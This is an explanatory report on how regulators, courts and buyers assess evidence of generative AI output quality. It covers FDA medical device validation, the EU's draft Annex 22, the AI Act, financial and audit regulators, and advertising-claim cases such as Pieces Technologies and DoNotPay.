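# Evaluation evidence for generative AI outputs: what regulators need and what benchmark reports give them

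## Why generative AI is hard to vouch for

Generative artificial intelligence is software that makes new content, such as text, images, audio or computer code, on request. The best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Companies now build these models into products that summarise medical notes, answer customers' questions and draft legal documents. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers want evidence that they can rely on what these products write, but developers mostly publish benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models.

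Much of the most careful official writing on the problem comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has required medical device makers to validate their software since the 1990s. Its difficulties with generative AI also arise outside medicine.

### What a generative model produces

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose the text so far is "Take one tablet", and the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.6, "twice" 0.3 and all other tokens a combined 0.1. A program that always picks the most likely token writes "daily", but chatbots commonly draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which would produce "twice" about three times in ten.

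The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a huge collection of text well. These collections are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers. The model learns relations between words or pixels, and its answer on one subject can draw on irrelevant material about another. Sometimes the result is a hallucination, a false statement that may look just like a true one.

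Older medical AI, such as programs that outline a tumour on a scan or score a patient's risk of sepsis, also uses machine learning. But the FDA noted in the same briefing that people generally consider these programs reproducible. Each also gives one narrow kind of answer, which a tester can compare with a known diagnosis.

### How the older approval method works

*General Principles of Software Validation* (FDA, 2002) describes a method that manufacturers still follow for software in medical devices. The manufacturer first writes down what the software must do for its intended use. A tester then runs it on defined inputs and compares each outcome with an expected result set in advance. The records must allow an objective pass/fail decision. After any change, even a small one, the manufacturer must re-establish that the software is valid.

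Suppose a program calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight. The specification gives the formula and the permitted weights, say 3 to 200 kilograms. The tester tries both limits, a few values in between, a value outside the range and a letter instead of a number. The tester has little need to try every weight, because the same weight always gives the same dose and a reviewer can see in the code that one formula covers the whole range.

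The FDA wrote that nobody can test software exhaustively, except for the simplest programs, and that a test that finds no errors may only have been superficial. It therefore also asked for design reviews, code inspections and other checks. The older method depended on reasoning from the tested cases to the many untested ones. This works only if the tested cases resemble the rest, there is a right answer to compare with, the same input always gives the same output, and the product doesn't change. Generative AI puts all of these conditions in doubt.

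### Where the method breaks down

The dose calculator has 1,971 valid inputs if it accepts weights in steps of a tenth of a kilogram. A chatbot accepts any text, and a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The FDA discussed this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which invites comment and sets no policy. The usual approach is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the agency wrote that for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

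Generative AI is hard to vouch for because a model may treat two requests quite differently even when they look alike to a person. The endless range of possible inputs would not by itself prevent testing, since word processors also accept endless inputs and people test those. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) describes how his group ran about 560,000 tests on three models, changing inputs in ways that have a known effect on the right answer. A paraphrase, for instance, should leave the answer unchanged. On average, 18% of the tests appeared to fail. The group checked 937 of these apparent failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real, which would put the true rate nearer 11% if those were typical. All three models, including GPT-4, are now old, so the figure should not be applied to current products. The false alarms are the more lasting lesson, because they came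 largely from the difficulty of deciding by machine whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

A *test oracle* is whatever software testers use to decide whether a test passed or failed. For the dose calculator, the oracle is the formula. A summary, a conversation or a piece of advice has many acceptable versions, varying in style, structure and detail, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a survey of the field. Terragni adds that human experts may not agree on what a correct output looks like. Comparing texts word for word doesn't solve the problem. "No fracture seen" and "no sign of a fracture" share few words but mean the same to most readers, while deleting "no" from either reverses its meaning. A check strict enough to catch the deleted word will tend to reject the harmless rewording, and a looser check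 may accept both.

Generative AI can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says correctness therefore becomes "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a prompt has a failure rate instead of a single pass or fail. If a system gets a given request wrong one time in ten, a single trial will miss the fault nine times in ten, and even ten independent trials will miss it about 35% of the time. Variation also makes regression testing less reliable. In a regression test, a tester reruns old cases after a change to the software and looks for differences, but a generative model's output may differ even when nothing has changed. A developer can reduce the variation by making the software always choose the most likely token, though conditions on the computers that run the model can still alter the output. Even a system that gives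 the same answer every time may be wrong every time.

The last condition, that the product stays the same, fails because most companies build on a model that its supplier can change. Few train their own large models. They use a foundation model, a general-purpose model often bought from another firm and commonly accessed over the internet. The product's own maker can also make changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's list of parts that can change includes the instructions given to the model, the way the product looks up documents and the guardrails that block unwanted answers.

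Many software failures have come from changes to the software. The FDA reviewed 3,140 medical device recalls from between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 to software. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the software first went into production and distribution. Manufacturers in 2002 also used purchased software, and the FDA held them responsible for it, but a program installed from a disk stayed the same until someone replaced it. A firm that rents a model over the internet may not learn of a change unless its supplier tells it or its own checks detect it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is now asking what contracts or technical controls would let manufacturers detect such updates and respond.

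The aims of the older method still apply. Covington, a law firm, reads the FDA as keeping its existing concepts (testing before sale, clinical validation, monitoring afterwards) and planning no separate standard of evidence for generative AI, while warning that these concepts may be hard to apply in practice. That seems right. A maker still has to show that the product does its job, and most of the difficulty is in finding evidence that would show it.

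### The model and the product

Much of the published evidence is about models, but people rely on products. *STELLAR* (2026), which presents a method for finding failures automatically, defines an LLM application as software that uses a language model to process text or similar input and generate output. It tests NaviQA, which takes drivers' spoken requests and might recommend a route that no car can drive or overlook the minimum rating a user asked for. The fault could lie in the model, but it could equally be in the map data or the code that passes the request along, and a score for the model alone would not reveal faults there.

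The outputs therefore depend on the whole *configuration*: the model version, the prompt, the settings, the retrieval sources (documents the product looks up and passes to the model) and the filters. Two products built on the same foundation model can differ widely in quality. Providers and deployers also have different responsibilities. The *provider* puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the *deployer* uses it. If a hospital buys a summarising tool, the hospital is the deployer and the software company that sells the tool is the provider. The company that trained the underlying model may be neither.

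The FDA focuses on the product. It "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", in a line quoted by Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Under the approach the agency is considering, the final device would be evaluated as configured for real use.

### What makes an output good

*Output quality* is how far a system's outputs are correct, complete, relevant, consistent and safe to rely on for a stated use. In practice it comes apart into several properties:

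- Correctness: the statements in the output are true.
- Completeness: nothing is missing that the reader needs for the task.
- Faithfulness to sources: every statement has support in the documents the system worked from.
- Stability: the substance stays the same across repeated runs and reasonable changes of configuration.
- Fitness for the use: the output is relevant, clear and safe for the people who will act on it.

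A tool that summarises leases for tenants might accurately report the rent, deposit and end date but leave out a clause that lets the landlord end the tenancy at two months' notice. The summary would be correct and faithful to the lease but incomplete, and a tenant who relied on it to decide whether to sign would have no way of noticing the omission. A summary can also be faithful but incorrect, for example if it repeats a misstatement of deposit law in the lease.

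Whether an output is fit for use depends on who is reading it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of an answer that suits a technical lead but may be useless to a product manager. This is one reason testers can do little with requirements like "helpful" or "harmless", which are often all that a developer has written down. Someone has to define "helpful" for the particular reader and task before a tester can mark an output right or wrong.

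People want more from an AI system than good outputs. A tool could write perfect lease summaries and still leak its users' documents. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK public bodies, lists 21 quality attributes, including security, accessibility and ease of maintenance.

### Testing, evaluation, audit and assurance

People in this field use several words for checking a system, and not always in the same way. The table gives the meanings used in this report.

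| Term | Meaning | For the lease tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running a system on chosen inputs and checking what comes out | Feeding it 200 leases and inspecting the summaries |
| Evaluation | Measuring how a model or system behaves against stated criteria | Finding the share of summaries that omit a termination clause |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models | A public set of contract questions that ranks the models the tool might use |
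| Audit | An assessment of whether a firm complies with laws, industry standards or its own policies | Checking that the provider kept the test records its policy requires |
| Assurance | Justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements, together with the work of establishing it | The evidence and argument that a housing charity could examine before offering the tool to tenants |

The UK framework makes one of these distinctions differently, using "testing" only for the whole system and "evaluation" only for the model inside it. A reader who sees either word in a supplier's document should check whether the supplier measured the system or the model.

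*AI Assurance* (2025), from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, notes that people sometimes use "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably. The difference matters because a provider can pass an audit by following all of its own policies and still sell a poor product, if those policies set too low a standard.

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes it as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system. Its goal is "justified trust", meaning trust that rests on reliable evidence. Communication is part of the definition because the people who must decide are seldom the people who ran the tests. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which covers software that device makers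 use in their factories and quality systems, describes assurance as establishing *and maintaining* confidence that software is fit for its intended use. When another company can alter the foundation model, maintaining that confidence may take more work than establishing it.

A regulator assessing a generative AI product has to decide whether particular people may rely on that system for a particular use, and on what evidence. A general verdict on whether the technology is good is not enough. The evidence has to cover the configuration on offer and the task people will use it for. It also has to account for who those people are, because a clinician may catch an error that a patient would act on.

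## What regulators ask for

Regulators in medicine, finance, auditing and data protection broadly agree that a company should test a generative AI product before people rely on it, watch how it performs afterwards and keep a person responsible for the result. They rarely specify what the company should measure or how well the product must perform. Their documents range from the European Union's AI Act, which is law, to the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which is not binding.

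### Medical devices

The FDA's paper of August 2026 is detailed, but the agency wrote that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not convey what evidence the FDA will expect in future applications. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. That month, officials from the FDA and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) were still discussing how to develop suitable frameworks, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

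Formal guidance could take years. Covington points to the FDA's earlier work on medical AI in general, where a 2019 discussion paper led to an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance came only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case. The first predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer agree specified future changes with the FDA in advance, appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Manufacturers applying today must still satisfy the FDA's reviewers under existing device law, and they may learn as much from the reviewers' recent decisions as from the paper.

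The paper's main proposal is a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently a function of the product acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on the first axis:

- Informational, non-directive: the software gives information, such as a person's risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
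- Informational, action-directing: the software pushes someone towards an action, such as seeking emergency care.
- Action-taking, supervised: the software acts, but a health professional oversees it.
- Action-taking, fully autonomous: the software acts on its own.

The second axis can matter more than the first. Among the FDA's examples, as Innolitics relays them, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust an insulin dose ranks high, even though the software only gives advice in each case. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

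A product can also move along the first axis during a conversation. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, an output becomes more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Suppose a diabetes chatbot starts by explaining what insulin does, then tells a user that last night's reading was high, and ends with the number of units that people in her position usually take. The chatbot never tells her to do anything, but she will probably read that number as her dose. A tester who checked each answer separately could miss the change.

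Arnold & Porter lists other factors that could raise the risk. Patients may be less able than clinicians to judge whether an output is reliable, and the FDA asks whether generalists may be less able than specialists. For tools that decide who needs urgent care, the agency is concerned about both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. Testers have to count both, because a tool that sent everyone to hospital would never miss a heart attack but would fill emergency departments with people who didn't need to be there.

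*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, independence stands in for probability, because an error is more likely to do harm when nobody is there to catch it. It is only a partial substitute, because the grid leaves out how often the product is wrong. A triage tool that errs with one patient in ten falls in the same square as one that errs with one in ten thousand. That makes sense if the square determines how much evidence the manufacturer must provide, and that evidence is then used to judge whether the product is good enough.

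The FDA has not yet worked out either step. It is considering laboratory benchmarks followed by some form of clinical confirmation, both in proportion to the risk. But Covington notes that the agency has not assigned a level of scrutiny to any region of the grid, explained how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices, or said which generative AI functions count as devices.

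Lenz raises a more basic problem, which is that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Manufacturers normally derive their *acceptance criteria*, the results a product must reach to pass, from these requirements. Lenz thinks the FDA should arguably have addressed this before any discussion of risk. That seems right, since a manufacturer whose product lands in the riskiest corner of the grid learns that it must test rigorously, but still doesn't know what results would count as passing.

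### Factories that make medicines

European medicines inspectors have written much more specific demands, though for a narrower kind of AI. Factories anywhere that supply medicines to the EU must follow its good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. In July 2025 regulators published Annex 22, a draft addition to those rules that covers artificial intelligence. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of inspectorates.

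One use that fits the draft is a model that looks at photographs of filled vials and accepts or rejects each one. PIC/S's *Annex 22* would have the manufacturer proceed roughly as follows:

1. Describe the intended use in detail, including the common and rare variations in what the model will see.
2. Have an expert in the process set the acceptance criteria and get them approved before the acceptance tests begin. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
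3. Collect test data that represent the full range of use, cover every relevant subgroup and are numerous enough for adequate statistical confidence. The labels must be correct to a very high degree.
4. Keep the test data away from the people who develop the model, with access controls, a log and no stray copies.
5. Follow an approved test plan, and justify any departure from it, including any test data left out.
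6. Once the model is in use, control changes to it and monitor both its performance and its inputs.

For the vials, the subgroups might be cracks, floating particles and missing stoppers. If human inspectors now catch 97% of cracked vials, the model must catch at least 97%. The order of the steps matters because a manufacturer that saw a result of 94% first would be tempted to call it adequate. Separating the staff guards against developers tuning the model to test cases they know, perhaps without meaning to.

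These requirements don't apply to generative AI, because the draft covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, a factory may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

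The draft's stated ground for the exclusion is that outputs vary. This is not the best argument for it. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that drug makers have long controlled processes that vary, such as laboratory assays that use living cells, and have always employed people, who vary more. The better argument is that generative models make four of the draft's own controls hard to apply:

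- Independent test data: the manufacturer usually can't inspect the huge body of text on which another company trained the model. It therefore can't show that the test cases, or near copies of them, were absent, and a good score may partly reflect memory.
- Explanations: the draft asks which features of an input led to a decision. A language model will readily explain itself, but the explanation is simply more generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.
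- Confidence scores: the draft suggests that a model could answer "undecided" when its confidence is low. A language model's probabilities concern the next token, and a false statement can be very probable. If 5 mg is the usual dose in its training text, it may write "5 mg" with high probability when the record in front of it gives 50.
- Change control: a supplier that hosts the model may alter it without the manufacturer being able to tell.

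The first and last of these depend partly on how the manufacturer gets its model. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can freeze it. The draft also accepts test data captured after training has finished. A language model can't have memorised a factory's unpublished reports written after that date, though it may have seen similar ones. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to avoid by choosing a different supplier. These points make a good case against letting a hosted model take critical decisions unchecked, but a weaker case against all critical uses of generative models.

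The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025), an industry body, raised similar objections in its comments on the draft. It asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical work where a manufacturer has evaluated it rigorously and justified its use by the risk. It also complained that the split between critical and non-critical uses is too crude and that the draft never explains "direct impact". Suppose a language model summarises the investigation of a contaminated batch, and a quality manager reads the summary before deciding whether to release the medicine. A company could argue that the impact is indirect because the manager decides, while an inspector could reply that the manager relies on the summary. Under the draft, whether the company should use the tool depends on whether that impact counts as direct.

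ISPE was less convincing on what should replace the usual measures. It noted that standard classifier scores do not apply to generated text, and offered several alternatives, including relevance, logical coherence and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a system gave a statement and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A system that is 90% sure of a statement scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower is better. The score penalises false confidence, but someone still has to establish which statements were true. Relevance and coherence do not show that a text is accurate, since a relevant and coherent batch report can give the wrong temperature.

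Industry groups also make conflicting requests about how detailed the guidance should be. ISPE asked regulators to state what they want to see but not how to achieve it, and proposed deleting most of the detail on keeping test data independent. At a meeting in February 2026, other industry associations asked for more practical guidance, with templates, checklists or examples covering evidence and validation. According to the EMA's notes of the meeting (2026), regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. The same notes report about 1,300 public comments on Annex 22.

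The EMA is now reconsidering the exclusion. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, said in an interview that the drafters have to decide whether the text can shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects patients and products and how a manufacturer can reduce the risk (Cuddy and O'Connell, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026).

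The agency held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026 and reserved the second day for the drafters. The EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* lists the questions it sent to experts, which show that much remains unsettled. The agency asked what validation data, stress tests and analyses of failures would justify relying on guardrails, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

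Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Drapeau reports that the inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year. A more permissive text seems likely, but lifting the exclusion would not by itself specify what evidence a factory must produce. The draft's present requirements are written for a different kind of model than generative AI usually is.

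The FDA took a different approach for medicines in draft guidance from January 2025. As Drapeau describes it, a company would follow seven steps to show that a model is credible for one defined use. Older, binding rules also cover manufacturers' use of AI. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI-written specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The agency relied on an existing regulation about that unit's duties.

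### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already bases most of its testing duties on how a system is used rather than on the type of model inside it. Its strictest requirements for products apply to high-risk systems. These include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI in certain products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. A language model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, as an older scoring program would be, but a chatbot that helps staff write emails usually isn't.

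Four provisions bear most directly on evidence of output quality:

- Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose.
- Article 9(8) requires the provider to test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose.
- Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that give the level of accuracy to expect, the metrics behind it and any known circumstances that could affect it.
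- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and requires the provider to declare that level and its metrics in the instructions.

For example, the provider of a tool that summarises CVs for employers might decide before testing that no more than 1% of summaries may omit a qualification that the job requires. This is a probabilistic threshold because it allows some failures but limits how often they occur. The provider would then run the tests and publish the level of accuracy in the instructions, perhaps with a warning that the tool does worse on scanned documents. An employer could use these figures to decide whether the tool is good enough for its own vacancies.

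The Act doesn't require the provider to choose 1% over 5%, or to count omissions at all. A provider that measured only grammar would struggle to defend the metric as appropriate, but many other choices are defensible, and they can produce very different results for the same tool. If one provider counted omitted qualifications and another counted invented ones, both could declare "99% accuracy", but an employer couldn't use those figures to compare the tools.

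Harmonised standards are supposed to narrow these choices. European standards bodies write these voluntary technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards for high-risk AI missed their original 2025 deadline.

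As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because companies would otherwise have to comply before the standards were ready. Providers can check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to their product.

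The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, including signed and dated test reports. Often no outsider examines these before release, since the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves. Separate duties for companies that supply foundation models began to apply in August 2025. These companies must give firms that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do.

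### Banks and other financial firms

American bank regulators have had guidance on checking models since 2011, long before generative AI was in common use. Banks rely on models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, asked them to validate these models and compare their predictions with what later happened. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2, which leaves out generative AI altogether. The reason it gives is that generative and agentic models are "novel and rapidly evolving", in a sentence quoted by American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. (Agentic systems carry out tasks of several steps with some independence.)

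The European draft of Annex 22 excluded generative AI from critical work in factories, whereas the American agencies only excluded it from the scope of this guidance and did not tell banks to avoid it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that banks must still manage the risks of such tools under the expectations that apply to everything they do.

Banks have guidance written for conventional credit-scoring models, but only general principles for a language model that drafts the memo a loan officer reads before approving a large loan. The memo is much harder to validate than a credit score, yet each bank has to invent its own test for it. The agencies may still have been wise not to write detailed rules for a technology that changes so fast.

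The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. It is still useful as a description of good practice. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, notes that the guidance discusses how to validate products bought from other companies, a problem that most users of generative AI share.

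The OCC also announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to gather facts and views from the public, usually as an early step towards guidance. On 9 July, almost three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

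In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers two of them especially relevant. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for their areas of the business.

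Both affect what a firm would need to show, although neither mentions accuracy scores. If a bank's chatbot explains mortgages, for example, it matters under the Consumer Duty whether customers understood the explanation well enough to choose, which a test of factual correctness alone wouldn't show.

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of what firms do well and badly. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and its programmes, including one in which firms test AI in live markets. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes the purpose as helping firms apply the existing rules.

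O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the regulator named "overreliance" on AI providers as one risk. In evaluation, an obvious form of overreliance would be accepting a supplier's test results without checking whether they hold for the firm's own customers.

Such examples can show a firm what its supervisors have approved of, but they don't set a minimum standard. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. Six days later the FCA published a separate page of expectations for agentic AI, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

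### Auditors and personal data

An auditor has to gather enough reliable evidence to support an opinion on a company's accounts. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, lists "risk of deficient output" as one danger of using AI for this work. If a language model's summary of 300 contracts leaves out a large penalty clause, the accounts may omit a liability, and the auditor may sign them off. The summary therefore has to meet the standard for audit evidence, and the auditor remains responsible for the opinion regardless of what produced the summary.

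This gives audit firms a strong reason to know how often their tools fail, but they have not routinely tracked it. When the FRC reviewed the six largest UK firms in 2025, it found that they were not formally measuring how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. Such a firm can describe in detail how it approves a new tool and still have no figures on what happened after auditors started using it.

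The UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, which includes AI outputs that describe identifiable people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, said in its 2024 consultation on generative AI that how accurate an output needs to be depends on its purpose. For example, a model that summarises customers' complaints needs to be accurate because staff will act on its descriptions of real people, while a model that helps game designers invent storylines may not.

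The ICO also distinguishes statistical accuracy, which is how often a system gets things right, from accuracy in data protection law, which concerns whether the information about a particular person is correct. A complaints tool that is right about 99 customers in 100 has high statistical accuracy, but the hundredth customer still has a legal right to have the mistake corrected. A company that handles personal data therefore needs a way to find and fix individual errors, even if its system has high statistical accuracy.

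### What the rules share and what they leave open

The regimes largely agree on human review but give less guidance on how to show that it works. Draft Annex 22 comes closest. It lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task.

The article in *Pharmaceutical Online*, by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, shows how such review can fail. A drug company used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of incidents in its factories, and its quality team approved each grade. Every grade looked plausible. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had never graded an incident at one packaging site as high-risk, though some deserved it. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products and relied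 on words like "sterile", which rarely came up in packaging. The reviewers missed the error because they checked one grade at a time, and it was visible only when many grades were compared.

Monitoring caught what human review had missed, so regulators have good reason to ask for both. Drapeau suggests also testing whether reviewers notice an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. This would produce a detection rate instead of a general assurance that someone reads the output.

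The choice of measure is harder to settle by rule because omissions matter most in some products and invented information in others. Regulators could reasonably leave that choice to companies and require them to defend it. Leaving the threshold to companies is harder to justify, since they have an obvious interest in setting it low. The AI Act requires the provider to set a threshold in advance but doesn't specify a number, and the FDA's paper doesn't specify one either.

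Annex 22 sets the most definite rule, that a model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. The rule is attractive because it needs no universal threshold and would transfer easily to other fields. But few organisations can apply it yet because, as Drapeau observes, most have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. They would first have to give staff the same test as the model.

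Matching the human error rate may not be enough. Suppose clerks and a language model each make two errors in 100 letters, but the clerks misspell names while the model invents deadlines. The model's letters would be less safe despite the equal error rate. A useful comparison would have to count serious errors separately, which requires someone to decide which errors are serious.

The table sets out the demands as they bear on generative AI.

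| Regime | Who must show what | To whom | When | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Device manufacturers: that the finished product performs as intended, with more evidence for riskier functions | FDA reviewers | Before sale and during use | No; existing device law does |
| PIC/S and EMA, draft Annex 22 | Medicine makers: that a model meets criteria approved in advance, on independent test data; no generative AI in critical uses | GMP inspectors | Before use, after changes and during use | Not while it is a draft; existing GMP rules do |
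| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: that the system meets metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, with its accuracy declared | Deployers, through the instructions; authorities, through the technical documentation | Before release and throughout the system's life | Yes, from the date that applies to the product |
| Federal Reserve and others, SR 26-2 | Banks: nothing specific to generative AI, which falls under general risk management | Bank supervisors | Continuously | No; general duties on banks do |
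| FCA examples of practice, October 2026 | Financial firms: that their use of AI meets existing rules, such as the Consumer Duty | The FCA | Continuously | The examples do not; the rules do |
| FRC position on AI in audit | Auditors: that any AI output they rely on is good enough as audit evidence | FRC inspectors, through the audit file | During each audit | Guidance does not; auditing standards do |
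| ICO position on generative AI | Organisations that handle personal data: that outputs are accurate enough for their purpose | The ICO and the people concerned | Whenever they use personal data | Guidance does not; the UK GDPR does |

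## What consumer-protection enforcers, courts, insurers and buyers ask for

No regulator examines most generative AI products before they go on sale. Their makers may have to produce evidence later for an attorney general who doubts an advertisement, a judge deciding whether a jury may see an output, or an insurer. Buyers can ask for evidence before they sign, though some contracts limit what they may test and whom they may tell.

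### Accuracy claims in advertising

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to the Attorney General. Pieces had advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure, for "severe" ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. To check either claim, a hospital would need to know which errors counted as critical or severe, who looked for them, and how many summaries were checked, which would have to be a very large number for a rate this low.

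The state alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that the state relied on an ordinary consumer-protection statute, which forbids misleading practices in any trade. The intended use made the claim more serious. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes the agreement's description of the products as "meant to be relied on by physicians and other medical staff".

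Pieces denied wrongdoing and, as Healthcare Dive reports, stood by its error rate. It paid nothing, no court ruled on the claim, and Texas did not publish a rate of its own. The case therefore doesn't establish how often the summaries were wrong.

Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and how staff might misuse the products. A hospital could use these disclosures to judge whether Pieces defines a severe error the way the hospital's own doctors do.

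The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law across the United States, has brought similar cases. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and never employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents and advice. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims about its chatbot. The FTC did not have to prove that the documents were bad, because the company had compared its service to a human lawyer without evidence.

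In the other case, the FTC did have a test result. Workado sold a detector that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, so the case concerns a classifier and not the quality of generated text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% on general-purpose content, little better than chance. The agency's analysis in the Federal Register (2025) notes that Workado had claimed its accuracy held across all types of AI-generated text, but the complaint alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. Makers of generative tools can easily repeat this mistake, because a score on one kind of text supports claims only about that kind, and customers may use the tool on others.

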